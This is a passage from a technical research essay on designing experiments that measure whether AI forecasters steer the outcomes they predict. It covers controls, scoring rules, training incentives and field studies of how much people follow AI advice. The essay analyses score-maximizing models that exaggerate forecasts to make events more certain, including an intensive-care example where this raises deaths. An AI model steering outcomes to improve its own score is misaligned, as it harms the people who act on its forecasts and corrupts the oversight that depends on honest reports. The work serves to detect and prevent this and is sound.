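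The best way to separate these effects from steering is to add a control copy whose outcomes depend on another copy's answer. Suppose that at a weight of 0.4, the experimental copy has learned to answer 80% to the 60% question, so the event happens 68% of the time. The control copy gets the same question, but the experimenter blends the experimental copy's 80% into the outcome instead of the control's own answer. The control's event also happens 68% of the time, with equally noisy outcomes, but the control's answer doesn't affect them, so its best answer is 68%. The 12-point gap between the two answers is evidence that the experimental copy is responding to influence over its own score.

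The control copy is an imperfect match because its training doesn't reward exaggeration, so its lowest attainable penalty is 0.218, slightly better than the experimental copy's 0.232. The control is still a much closer comparison than a copy trained with no blending, whose event would happen only 60% of the time.

The nearest precedent is a method that Krueger and colleagues call context swapping. They moved learners between parallel copies of an environment, so that each learner's actions benefited whichever learner arrived next. They tried this on the number-prediction task described earlier and on a game in which each player faced its own previous move. Cooperating lowered the player's reward in the current round but raised it in the next. The training was meant to reward only the current round, so the player should never have cooperated. Adding an outer loop that copied the most successful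 players made cooperation common. Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly its level without the outer loop, though with only ten players and copying after every round, the players still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Swapping did not work well in Krueger and colleagues' simulation of a news recommender, where each recommendation changed readers' interests and their loyalty to the service, and these changes accumulated. The swapped-answer control therefore suits separate one-off questions better than a market with a long shared history.

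Another problem is that copies of the same model tend to answer alike. If both copies answer high on the same occasions, high answers will correlate with high outcomes even in the control, and training might reward the control copy as though it had influence. Something similar happened in Krueger and colleagues' game without an outer loop. One standard learning method kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. The player usually repeated its previous move, so it tended to cooperate in rounds where that previous move had already raised the reward.

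To reduce this risk, the experimenter can train the two copies from different random starting points and ask each question several times. When the control's answer is higher than its average for that question, the experimental copy's answer should be no more likely than usual to be high. If the two copies' answers are still correlated, the experimenter can pair the control's answer with a randomly chosen answer that the experimental copy gave to the same question on another occasion.

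### Telling steering from a correct allowance

An honest answerer may also change its answers as leverage rises. The coin-flip example in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's 2020 paper illustrates the distinction. In a version where the baseline differs from the self-consistent answer, the chance of heads is 60% if the forecast is 50%, and each point the forecast moves above or below 50% moves that chance by ε points in the same direction. The table compares an answerer that ignores its influence, one that allows for it correctly, and one that maximizes its expected Brier score.

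| Leverage ε | Ignores influence | Allows for it correctly | Maximizes its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 61.1% | 62.5% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 64.3% | 75% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 66.7% | 100% |

An answer of 66.7% is accurate at a leverage of 0.4, but it's an exaggeration at 0.2. Without measuring leverage accurately, the experimenter can't tell which it is.

A model's answers can also rise without the model understanding its influence. Suppose someone repeatedly refits a model to the latest outcomes at a leverage of 0.3. It might answer 60% at first, then 63%, then 63.9%, and eventually settle at the self-consistent answer of 64.3% just by correcting its errors.

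Oesterheld and colleagues bounded two useful distances, from the answer to the resulting probability and from the answer to the self-consistent answer, but the direction of the gap also matters. At a leverage of 0.3, an answerer that ignores its influence answers 60%, which is 3 points below the resulting probability. The score-maximizing answer of 75% is 7.5 points above the probability it produces. An answerer that correctly allows for its influence gives an answer equal to the resulting probability.

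It also helps to express each answer as a fraction of the way from the self-consistent answer to the benchmark. Zero means the model correctly allows for its influence, and 1 means it perfectly maximizes its score. A model that always goes halfway would answer 61.8% at a leverage of 0.1 and 83.3% at 0.4. Its tendency to steer is the same at both settings because the fraction stays at one half, even though its answers seem to accelerate. If the fraction jumps, the model's behavior has probably changed. At low leverage, the two reference points are close together and small errors can change the fraction a lot, so the experimenter should plot the raw answers as well.

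Overconfidence can look a lot like steering, because an overconfident model also gives answers that are too high for likely events and too low for unlikely ones. But it should do this even when leverage is zero and in the swapped-answer control. The part of the exaggeration that appears only when the model can influence its own outcomes is much better evidence of steering.

Accuracy can't show whether a model is steering in the bank example, because forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. A model that avoids 60% might be steering, but ordinary retraining can have the same effect. If a model starts at 61%, slightly more than 61% of banks will fail, and retraining will move its answer up until it ends near 90%. Comparing copies trained with the Brier score to copies trained with the two-draw score can distinguish steering from the effect of retraining, since the two-draw score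 doesn't reward certainty. If both groups avoid 60% equally often, retraining is the more likely cause.

### Where to place the settings

Evenly spaced settings are often a poor choice for finding a bend. In the blended 60% question, weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 put the benchmark at 67.5%, 80% and 100%, so most of the movement happens between three points. Weights of about 0.25, 0.33, 0.4 and 0.43 give benchmarks that are closer together, at 65%, 70%, 80% and 90%. Adding 0, 0.1 and 0.2 covers the range where a threshold theory predicts no steering.

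Testing several baselines can show whether a bend comes from the scoring rule or from the model. For baselines above 50%, the benchmark reaches 100% at a lower weight when the baseline is higher. If a model's answers also turn sharply upward at lower weights for higher baselines, the model is probably following the benchmark. A bend at the same leverage for every baseline would be better evidence of a threshold in the model itself.

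An experiment should include at least two settings on each side of a suspected bend, with some close to it. In Bao and Hommes's housing markets, behavior changed sharply between feedback strengths of 0.71 and 0.86, but they tested no strengths in between, so the change could have been a sudden step or a steep slope. An experimenter can begin with a few widely spaced settings, then add more where the answers change fastest.

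The more precisely the experimenter knows the leverage, the closer together the settings can usefully be. A blending formula sets the leverage exactly. In a simulated market, the experimenter can estimate it by assigning answers of 0% and 100% to 5,000 cases each, which gives a standard error of about 0.01 when outcomes are near 50%. Settings with leverage of 0.40 and 0.43 would then be just about distinguishable. With 500 cases each, the standard error would be about 0.03, and it would be uncertain which setting had more leverage.

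Each setting also needs several separately trained copies. Asking one copy thousands of questions gives a precise estimate of how that copy behaves, but another might behave differently, as happened in Krueger and colleagues' game, where the runs split three to two. If some copies steer at a setting and others don't, their average could rise smoothly even though each copy changes suddenly. Plotting each copy separately reveals this. An experimenter who searches for a bend may also find one by chance, and should check that it reappears in a fresh set of copies.

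## Making sure training and instructions connect the answerer to its influence

An answerer can have exactly the influence the experimenter intended and still have no incentive to steer how its questions resolve. It has that incentive only if training rewards it for the outcomes its answers produce, or if it already aims for a good score and knows that it can affect that score.

In the previous section's coin-flip example, heads has a 60% chance after a forecast of 50%, and leverage is ε. The table shows where five kinds of training lead a model in the long run under the Brier score.

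| Training method | Answer at ε = 0.1 | Answer at ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching old records, from a time when the published forecast was always 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Gradient steps on new outcomes, treating each outcome as fixed | 61.1% | 64.3% |
| Gradient steps that include the answer's effect on the outcome | 62.5% | 75% |
| Reinforcement learning on the scores its own answers earn | 62.5% | 75% |
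| Keeping the copies with the best scores | toward 62.5% | toward 75% |

Raising the answerer's influence from 0.1 to 0.3 does not change the answers of a model trained on old records. If the model is trained with gradient steps that treat outcomes as fixed, the increase changes its answers only as much as honest reporting requires. An experimenter who used either method and found no steering would learn nothing about how steering grows with influence.

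### What each kind of training rewards

Treutlein and Hudson point out in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that a model trained on old records may learn how people react to forecasts but never gains anything by using that knowledge.

Training on new outcomes doesn't necessarily fix this. In gradient descent, software calculates how the penalty would change if the answer moved slightly, then moves the answer in the direction that lowers it. For an outcome y of 1 or 0, the penalty is (q − y)² and its slope is 2(q − y). The calculation treats y as a constant, even if the answer helped to produce it. Averaged over many outcomes, the slope is

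2(q − r),

where r is the true probability once people have reacted. This is zero when q equals r, so training stops at a self-consistent answer. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that a model starting close enough to such an answer will settle there, provided that people's reactions aren't too strong.

If the calculation also includes the answer's effect on r, the slope becomes

2(q − r) + ε(1 − 2q).

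The extra term is the incentive to make the event more certain. At the self-consistent answer of 64.3%, with ε at 0.3, the first term is zero and the extra term is about −0.09, so raising the answer lowers the penalty. The two terms cancel at an answer of 75%. The software needs a formula for how outcomes respond to answers, which is available in a blended experiment but not with real readers.

Reinforcement learning needs no such formula. The model tries different answers, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. On the blended 60% question, answers of 50% and 70% would both have an average penalty of 0.250 without influence, because they are equally far from 60%. At a weight of 0.4, the penalty for 70% falls to 0.234, while the penalty for 50% doesn't change. Training therefore favors 70%, even if the model has no information about why that answer scores better. Oesterheld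 and colleagues note that the same happens if a system estimates the average score of each possible answer and picks the highest.

Selecting among competing models can add the incentive to a training method that lacks it. Suppose each copy of a model learns by treating outcomes as fixed, but a developer repeatedly discards the copies with the worst live scores. Copies that happen to exaggerate slightly will survive more often.

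### The intensive-care unit

Rubi Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* gives an example in which the training method affects how many people die. An intensive-care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No prediction is self-consistent, because a prediction above 70% lowers the risk to 20% and any other prediction leaves it at 90%.

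The best-scoring prediction is exactly 70%, because it is the highest prediction that doesn't trigger extra care and so the closest to the 90% death rate that results without it. Its expected Brier penalty is 0.13, compared with 0.42 for a prediction of 71%. A perfect score-maximizer would therefore predict 70%, even though that leads to the most deaths.

Gradient training that treats outcomes as fixed never converges here. It pushes the prediction up when patients go without extra care and die, then down when they get it and survive. Just below the 70% threshold the average upward push is 0.4, and just above it the downward push is 1.0, so with small steps the prediction is above the threshold about 29% of the time. Overall, 70% of the patients die, so the forecasts look perfectly calibrated even though the hospital has no stable policy.

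The unit could instead ask for two predictions, the risk of death with extra care and the risk without it. The answerer could then steer the unit's decision in a different way. Deaths are easier to predict without extra care, because the 90% risk without it is closer to certainty than the 20% risk with it. The answerer therefore scores best by giving an honest 90% for the risk without extra care and a false figure above 90% for the risk with it. The unit then sees no reason to provide extra care, so nobody finds out that the figure for extra care was false.

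Hudson's remedy makes two predictors compete by subtracting each one's score from the other's. For each treatment, the unit acts on the more favorable of the two predictions. If one predictor reports that 95% of patients would die with extra care, the other can report the honest figure of 20%. The unit then provides the care, and the honest predictor wins by 0.56 Brier points. A predictor no longer gains by making the outcome more predictable, because both benefit equally and the gain cancels. Hudson proved that in every equilibrium the decision-maker picks the action it would prefer if it knew the truth, and that no scoring rule without this zero-sum form can guarantee the same while treating all outcomes alike. The proofs assume that both predictors know the true probabilities.

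The guarantee also depends on asking about each action separately. In the blended 60% question, suppose two copies compete and the computer blends in only the first copy's answer. At a weight of 0.4, the first copy loses if it exaggerates to 80%, because the event then has a probability of 68%, which is closer to the second copy's 60%. At a weight of 0.7, the first copy wins if it answers 100%, because the event then has a probability of 88%, which is closer to 100% than to 60%.

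### Training with and without the path through the decision

Hudson tested the remedy in a small simulation with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. A randomly initialized neural network set the true probability of each outcome, given the action and eight variables describing the situation. The models predicted the outcomes of every action, and a simulated decision-maker with random preferences usually chose actions with higher predicted value. Training used the standard logarithmic loss, and the gradient ran through the decision, so training rewarded the models for influencing it.

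Hudson compared ordinary training with two zero-sum versions. In one, the model competed against a frozen copy of itself that made identical predictions. In the other, randomly switching off parts of the network produced two slightly different predictions, which competed with each other.

Ordinary training produced the most accurate predictions for the actions the decision-maker actually chose. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose and then fell sharply, at which point the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Both zero-sum versions kept improving on both measures. Hudson explains that the distortion reinforces itself because the worse a model's prediction for an action, the more it gains by preventing the decision-maker from choosing that action, and the less incentive it has to correct the prediction. Pretraining the models on historical data made no major difference.

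In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to influence the decision, then tried to remove that behavior. Removing the gradient's path through the decision worked about as well as competition against an identical copy, because the two methods produce nearly the same gradients. Competition between slightly different predictions removed the behavior faster and more fully.

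After the path was removed, the decision-maker still read the models' predictions and acted on them, so the models kept their influence, but training no longer rewarded them for it. The experiment is a good demonstration that having influence is separate from having an incentive to use it. It can't show whether steering grows smoothly, because the path was either present or absent.

One way to add intermediate settings is to multiply the part of the gradient that passes through the decision by a number between 0 and 1. In the blended 60% question at a weight of 0.4, training leads to an answer of 60% with none of that gradient, 65% with half of it and 80% with all of it. The incentive differs across these three cases, but leverage stays at 0.4.

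The experimenter could also change leverage itself by making the decision more or less random. Hudson's decision-maker used a *softmax* rule, in which the chance of each action is proportional to exp(predicted value / T). The temperature T controls the randomness. Applied to the intensive-care unit, a similar rule would make the chance of extra care

1 / (1 + exp(−(q − 0.7)/T)).

A patient with a predicted risk of 80% would get extra care 73% of the time at T = 0.1 and 55% of the time at T = 0.5. Leverage is negative in the table because a higher predicted risk lowers the actual risk.

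| Temperature T | Leverage at an answer of 70% | Self-consistent answer | Best-scoring answer | Death rate after the best-scoring answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.35 | 58.9% | 57.1% | 59.5% |
| 0.1 | −1.75 | 64.5% | 59.4% | 72.0% |
| 0.02 | −8.75 | 68.4% | 64.0% | 86.6% |
| 0 (sharp threshold) | a sudden jump | none | 70% | 90% |

Any randomness turns the jump into a continuous curve, so a self-consistent answer exists again, by the argument Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate. The extra deaths from steering, compared with giving the self-consistent answer, increase as the randomness shrinks, from 0.6 per hundred patients at a temperature of T = 0.5 to 18 at T = 0.02. The self-consistent answer also changes with the temperature, so the experimenter has to recalculate it at every setting.

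### How changing the learning algorithm exposed the incentive

The 2020 experiments by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, described earlier, show how selection can expose an incentive that ordinary training leaves hidden. In one of their two "unit tests", a player played a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered the player's score by half a point immediately and raised it by a full point in the next round. A player that always cooperated averaged zero, while one that always defected averaged −0.5.

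The outer loop that Krueger and colleagues added, population-based training, replaced the worst 20% of learners each time it ran. Cooperation was most common with large populations and frequent replacement. It appeared even when selection followed every round and used only that round's reward, so a longer time horizon in selection can't be the whole explanation. Cooperation probably appeared in that case because of the correlation described earlier between a player's current and previous moves, which let cooperators collect the bonus from the round before. When the researchers instead used an outer loop that added up rewards across rounds, cooperation appeared only if the loop covered more than one round.

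Anyone running a dial experiment could introduce selection by accident. For example, a researcher who trains ten copies and keeps the one with the best live score has added an outer selection loop. Choosing between copies by their scores on already resolved questions is safer, because influence can't improve those scores.

Their news-recommender simulation shows a possible threshold, though in ability rather than leverage. Population-based training changed users more than ordinary training did when the recommender's accuracy was above about 60%, and less when it was below that. A weak model that shows no steering at any setting might therefore start to steer once it becomes a better forecaster.

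*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a later post, proposes running the game on language models but reports no results. It identifies a problem that any dial experiment on language models has to solve. The original test evaluates learning algorithms, which receive their goal as a reward, but a language model that has finished its initial training has to learn the goal some other way.

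The post considers explaining the goal in a prompt, but the result might depend heavily on the wording. It also considers fine-tuning the model with rewards for the current round only, which would be clearer. The author would treat cooperation after such training as fairly strong evidence of a dangerous model. Even then, the model might recognize the test, since the 2020 paper is probably in its training data, or it might cooperate because it is imitating people who plan ahead. One suggestion in the discussion below the post is to use situations far from anything in the training data, perhaps in an invented language, to make imitation less likely.

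A language model could also fail in a more speculative way. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) discusses models that absorb *functional decision theory*, which recommends cooperating with systems that reason as you do. A model trained only to predict the next word might then accept a worse score now to make later text more predictable for future copies of itself. If so, rewarding only the current answer during training wouldn't guarantee that the model ignores later ones.

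### Forecasters trained on the past

Developers now train language models to forecast by rewarding predictions that match real outcomes. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, using the Brier score as the reward. They later added 100,000 computer-generated questions. The model saw each question once, in chronological order. In a simulation, it earned $52 by betting one share on each of 1,265 later questions, but these bets couldn't move any prices.

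*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used the logarithmic score and 5,120 events. The paper describes the outcomes as independent of the model, and a separate system determined each one without seeing the model's forecasts. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent that searches for news and forecasts the same event on several dates. It drew 3,965 forecasting tasks from 1,028 Polymarket events and scored every forecast against an outcome that was already known.

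All three used reinforcement learning, which rewards steering when outcomes respond to answers. Here the outcomes had happened before training began, so leverage was zero. This is a sensible way to train a forecaster. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) made the same choice for testing. It replays three months of news to AI agents, and lists as an advantage that their predictions can't change what happens. One agent, GPT 5.5, was sometimes ahead of Polymarket's traders, including in a Super Bowl market with $700 million in trades. Forecasts like these could have moved prices if they had been published at the time.

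Switching these systems to live questions wouldn't automatically create an incentive to steer. Two of the three projects used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. All the answers share one outcome. Suppose a model answers the blended 60% question with both 50% and 70%, and the computer publishes one of them at random. At a weight of 0.4, each answer has an average penalty of 0.250, the same as without influence. The published answer's effect on the outcome changes both scores, and subtracting the average removes the part they share. Hudson's zero-sum scoring produces the same cancellation on purpose. An experimenter who wants the dial to create an incentive should therefore generate a separate outcome for each sampled answer.

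A small change to the scoring of resolved questions would do this. The experimenter keeps the recorded outcome with probability 1 − α, and otherwise draws "yes" with probability q. The chance of "yes" is then αq + (1 − α)p, which is the drift formula, and the experimenter never needs to know p. Averaging over the random draw gives a penalty of

(1 − α)(q − y)² + αq(1 − q),

where y is the recorded outcome. The second part falls as the answer approaches 0% or 100%, so it directly rewards certainty. Existing forecasting datasets could support a graded experiment this way, although calculating the benchmark answer still requires an estimate of p.

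The standard version of GRPO also divides each score by the spread of scores in its group, which can produce what looks like steering even at zero leverage. Turtel and colleagues found in their 2025 experiments that 39.3% of the resulting forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without the division. Ye and colleagues derived a formula for the distortion in large groups. For a 60% event with no leverage, training pulls a model whose answers cluster near 60% toward about 69%, and this target keeps rising as the answers rise. The experimenter should leave out the division, or the model will exaggerate even without leverage.

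### What a dial at test time can reveal

Adding the dial to a finished forecaster takes much less work than training one with it, but the dial can't affect the model's answers if the model isn't learning from its results and nobody tells it about its influence. It then receives the same input at every setting, so any difference between settings comes from chance or from leaked information about the setting.

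A test-time dial becomes useful when the model has some information about its influence. The experiment then measures how the model generalizes from fixed outcomes to cases where its answers affect the outcome. *Joint Scoring Rules* lists this generalization as one way steering could arise without anyone training for it. Another way is for the model to search through possible answers and pick the one with the best expected score. Such a model could start steering as soon as it learned the blending formula. Treutlein and Hudson describe a different possibility, in which the model adjusts its answer to match its beliefs and its beliefs to match its answer. This process can settle only on self-consistent answers.

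If a model steers when it has information about its influence, its existing training was enough to produce the behavior. If it doesn't, it might still learn to steer through training with rewards that depend on its influence. Testing the model before and after such training shows which tendencies it already had and which the rewards created.

### What to tell the answerer

The most direct approach is to state the blending formula and its weight in the question, which tests whether the model uses influence it has been told about. The instructions also need to give the model a goal. If they ask for the lowest possible Brier penalty, 80% is the correct answer to the 60% question at a weight of 0.4, and the experiment tests whether the model can find it. If they ask for the probability that will be accurate after publication, the correct answer is 60%, and a model that answers 80% is steering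 against its instructions. Running both versions helps to explain a null result. A model that answers 60% to both may not be able to find the better-scoring answer, while one that answers 80% only when asked to minimize its penalty can find that answer but doesn't give it when asked for an accurate probability.

Giving a model a false description of its influence can show whether it exaggerates because of what it believes or out of habit. Suppose training at a weight of 0.4 has taught a model to answer 80%, and the experimenter then says that its answer no longer affects anything. If the model goes back to 60%, its exaggeration depended on believing it had influence. If it stays at 80%, it has learned to exaggerate whether or not it has influence. A model trained without influence can instead be told that its answers carry a weight of 0.4. If it then answers 80%, past rewards for steering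 can't be the reason.

Letting the model discover its influence is closer to an ordinary learning problem, but it requires a lot of evidence. The model could see a list of its earlier answers and their outcomes. To distinguish a weight of 0.4 from zero at two standard errors, it would need about 300 outcomes after answers of 50% and another 300 after answers of 70%, all for questions with the same baseline. A forecaster that always answers 60% on these questions would never generate this evidence. If the model doesn't steer in this condition, it may simply not have detected its influence.

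Reinforcement learning avoids part of the problem because it tries varied answers and rewards the better ones. Training can therefore move the answers toward the benchmark even if the experimenter hides the weight. This tests whether rewards can produce steering without any description that might suggest it. But each copy of the model has to train at a single setting. If half the questions have a weight of 0 and half have a weight of 0.4, a model that can't tell them apart faces an average weight of 0.2. Its best answer to every 60% question is then 63.3%, so its answers will be the same at both settings.

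## Which dials resemble real use

In deployment, an answer's influence depends on how many people see it, how much they trust it, and whether they or an automatic rule act on it, rather than on a value someone sets. Researchers have measured several of these factors in real markets and in randomized experiments, so we can compare the dials with real influence.

### How far an answer reaches

*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) proposed a measure for companies whose predictions affect their users. A company's *performative power* is the largest average change in people's behavior that it could cause by changing its algorithm. Unlike leverage, this measure also depends on how far the answer can move. For a blended question with a baseline of 60% and a weight of 0.2, no answer can shift the probability by more than 12 points, so performative power is 0.12. Testing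 any single change to the algorithm gives a lower bound, because another change might have a larger effect.

Hardt and colleagues proved that a company with little performative power can gain little more by steering people's behavior than by learning from current data. In their model, people can change their behavior to get a better prediction, but doing so takes effort or money. A monopoly that can personalize its decisions has the most power, while two companies offering perfect substitutes may have none. An answerer's influence probably also depends on what other forecasts its readers can get.

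In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt measured a lower bound for search engines. Their browser extension randomly rearranged the results each time a participant searched. Between September 2023 and January 2024, it recorded 56,971 clicks by 85 people, nearly all on Google. Swapping the top two results cut the share of clicks going to Google's first choice from 43% to 24%, and moving that result to third place cut its share by 27 points. A one-place demotion combined with ads and a shopping box reduced that result's clicks by 66%.

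Whichever result appeared first got the most clicks on average. If we treat a ranking as a prediction of what people will click, several different first choices would each come true, like the self-consistent forecasts in the bank example. Relevance still mattered, since Google's own first choice got more clicks in the top position than the other results did there.

These effects apply only to people who use the search engine. In the researchers' example, a shopping site gets 80% of its referrals from Google, 70% of them while it ranks in the top two. If rearranging the results removes about 53% of those clicks, Google can redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the site's traffic. An episode share and a blending weight multiply in the same way.

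The participants were people the researchers knew or had contacted, and a ranking isn't a probability forecast, so the numbers don't apply directly to an answerer. The method can still be used, because it randomly assigns answers to people during their normal activities. However, real users tolerate only small changes. A similar test on Bing during the European Commission's investigation of Google ended after a week because the changes made the results worse.

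### How much people follow it

House prices give a measurement closer to forecasting. The property site Zillow publishes an estimate, called a Zestimate, for 104 million US homes. Fu, Jin and Liu (2023), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?*, used three updates to Zillow's algorithm in 2019 that suddenly changed most estimates although the homes hadn't changed. In Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh, a 1% higher estimate before a home went on sale raised the asking price by 0.733%. Once the asking price was set, a 1% higher estimate raised the sale price by 0.081%.

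For a $500,000 home, an estimate that is $5,000 too high would add about $3,700 to the asking price. The same error after listing would add about $400 to the sale price, not counting any effect through the asking price. One system's leverage can therefore differ about ninefold depending on whether the asking price or the sale price settles the question.

Reliance on the estimate also varies between homes. Yu (2020), in *Algorithmic Outputs as Information Source*, studied 120,482 sales around Philadelphia and found that buyers and sellers relied more on the estimate when their private information made it harder to agree on a price.

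*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring the leverage of advice from language models. In spring 2024, 400 South Korean employees divided a hypothetical pension among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. They then saw an AI-generated portfolio, randomly chosen to be either aggressive or conservative, and could revise their own. About 37% of the difference between the two AI portfolios appeared in people's final portfolios, whether or not the recommendation came with a short explanation.

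This average reflects both how many participants moved toward the recommendation and how far they moved. Of the participants, 81% changed their portfolios, and 95% of those moved toward the recommendation, going about halfway. Multiplying 0.81 by 0.95 and 0.5 gives 0.38, close to the 37% that Choi and colleagues measured. A dial with an episode share of about 0.77 and a weight of about 0.5 would produce roughly the same average.

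Other studies report higher rates of following advice, but they don't measure leverage. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, randomly assigned 2,302 people in the UK to 20-minute conversations with GPT-4o. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships said they had followed its advice, as did 59.5% of a control group that had only chatted about hobbies. Giving the model personal information about the user raised the first group's rate from 73.6% to 77.7%. These figures are self-reported, and some people might have done the same things anyway.

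People may also trust an AI without changing what they do. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person, and some with nobody. People rated the AI as much more trustworthy than the human advisers. Average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, but the differences were not statistically significant. The experiment compared having an adviser with not having one, so different AI recommendations might still have led to different donations.

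Sometimes an AI can influence a decision only through what its user says to the person making it. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes an experiment that gave randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot. The chatbot could affect prescriptions only by changing what patients knew and asked for, so its influence should depend on how receptive the doctor was. Doctors who saw these patients did not treat their other patients differently.

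*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models influence as the probability that someone consults an AI combined with the weight they give its advice. These closely match the episode share and the blending weight. In the paper's forecasting experiment with 69 people, participants who saw two AI recommendations still gave about a third of the weight to their own first guess. When getting the personal AI's advice took an extra step, some people didn't try and others tried but failed.

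Their model also includes a rival adviser that can predict the AI's recommendation and shifts its own advice the other way. If half of people consult the AI and give it a third of the weight, its average leverage over decisions is 0.17 without the rival's adjustment and about 0.04 with it. If everyone consults the AI, the rival can cancel its influence completely, so more readers don't always mean more leverage.

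### One model answering many people

If 1,000 traders consult separate advisers whose forecasts are each off by about 10 points in random directions, their average forecast will be off by about 0.3 points. If they all consult one model that is off by 10 points, the average will be off by 10. A widely used model's errors therefore influence the outcome more than the same number of independent errors would.

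This could matter in finance. Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice, according to an MIT Sloan headline. Research described by Stanford Graduate School of Business found that 83% of AI answers to financial questions mentioned liquidity (how easily someone can get at their money), though only 6% of users had raised it.

But a single model doesn't necessarily push everyone in the same direction. When Maier and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5.5 directly how to split the £97, it gave everything to charity in all 20 trials. In live conversations, the donations it suggested averaged £36.70 and varied widely, with a standard deviation of £18.40. The researchers attribute this to the model accommodating each user's perspective. An experiment in which everyone reads the same number therefore resembles a published forecast more than it resembles thousands of private chats.

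### Automatic decisions and returning data

Leverage can vary widely across the range of predictions when a decision follows automatically from a score. Suppose a bank charges more interest whenever an applicant's predicted risk of default exceeds 10%, and the extra interest raises the real risk by three percentage points. Changing the prediction from 9% to 11% then has a leverage of 1.5, but changing it from 11% to 20% has none.

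A prediction can make its outcome more or less likely, depending on the decision it leads to. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts two hospital models. One predicts which patients will soon return to the hospital so that staff can follow up and prevent it, which tends to make the predictions wrong. The other predicts death, and a high predicted risk may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, which can make the prediction come true.

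Outcomes that a model has influenced may then become training data. Zezulka and Genin's *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* discusses a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. These patients had survived because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. If doctors had used the scores to decide whom to admit, the patients would have lost the treatment that made them low-risk. Deaths among them would at least have shown that something was wrong. A self-fulfilling prediction of high risk is harder to catch because the records seem to confirm it.

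Retraining on such records also causes errors when the forecasts change. In their 2022 work on recorded predictions, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues analyzed outcomes that shift in proportion to the forecast. A model fitted while an old forecaster was in use will be wrong by the leverage times the difference between the old and new forecasts. With a leverage of 0.3 and forecasts that differ by 10 points, the error is 3 points.

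Errors can fade rather than keep growing. Zillow updates its estimates when it learns a home's asking and sale prices, and uses those prices to value similar homes. Fu and colleagues simulated this loop and found that disturbances faded, mainly because each step in the chain passed on less than the full change. The local price disturbances that followed the US declaration of a Covid emergency in March 2020 also faded within a few months.

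Zillow's accuracy figures show how an estimator's influence can affect its score. *It might not matter how wrong Zillow's price estimates are* (Legally Sociable, 2024) quotes press coverage reporting that about 94% of homes in Austin sell for within 10% of Zillow's last public estimate. Zillow also keeps a hidden estimate that ignores the asking price, and only 66% of homes sell for within 10% of that. Most of the gap could reflect the useful information in an asking price. But sellers partly base asking prices on earlier estimates, so some of the public estimate's accuracy may come from Zillow's own influence.

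### People who know an AI is predicting them

People can react to a prediction without seeing it. *AI prediction leads people to forgo guaranteed rewards* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested this with a version of Newcomb's paradox. Box A contained $1. Box B contained $3 if an AI had supposedly predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted they would take both. The contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking only Box B.

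In the first study, 41 of 100 people took only Box B when they believed an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26 of 100 when they believed a random wheel had filled the box. In a second study with 601 people, the figures were 42% to 45% with an AI and 15% with a random process. No AI was actually making predictions. People reacted somewhat more strongly in imagined scenarios where the predictor was a human expert, so the effect isn't specific to AI.

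This influence changes the baseline. It isn't leverage as defined here, because participants didn't know the prediction and so couldn't respond to its content. Participants in an episode-share experiment who know that a hidden forecast exists may behave differently from people who have never heard of it. The experimenter should tell participants the same thing about the AI in every episode, whether or not they see its answer.

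Naito and Shirado also had people play five rounds and see the supposed prediction after each one. When the AI always predicted that people would take both boxes, its accuracy rose from 48.5% to 69.3% over those rounds without any learning. This may be partly because players noticed that Box B was always empty. In the last round, 31% still took only Box B.

Other people act against predictions. In *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024) trained a model on about 15,700 decisions about how much money to share with a stranger. It predicted whether each new participant would give 0–25%, 25–50% or 50–100%. Overall, seeing the prediction did not significantly push people outside the predicted range, but they tended to give less within it. People who strongly dislike threats to their freedom gave less than the predicted range. Giving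 dropped most when a human overseer had deliberately withheld the prediction, which is another reason not to announce that an answer is hidden.

A reputation for accuracy might make this resistance stronger. Gorny and colleagues describe a 1975 experiment by Hannah and others, who told people that a personality test had predicted which of two designs they would choose. People went against the prediction more often when told its accuracy was moderate or high than when told it was low. So an experimenter can't assume that more trust always moves people toward the answer.

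### Comparing the dials

The table applies the same five tests to deployed systems and to each dial.

| Test | Deployed systems | Episode share | Blending | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does influence pass through people's decisions? | Usually, but some rules act automatically | Only if people act on the answers they read | No, a formula applies it | Yes, if their reactions are realistic |
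| Does it vary by question? | Yes | Only if the share or the reaction varies | Only if the weight varies | Yes |
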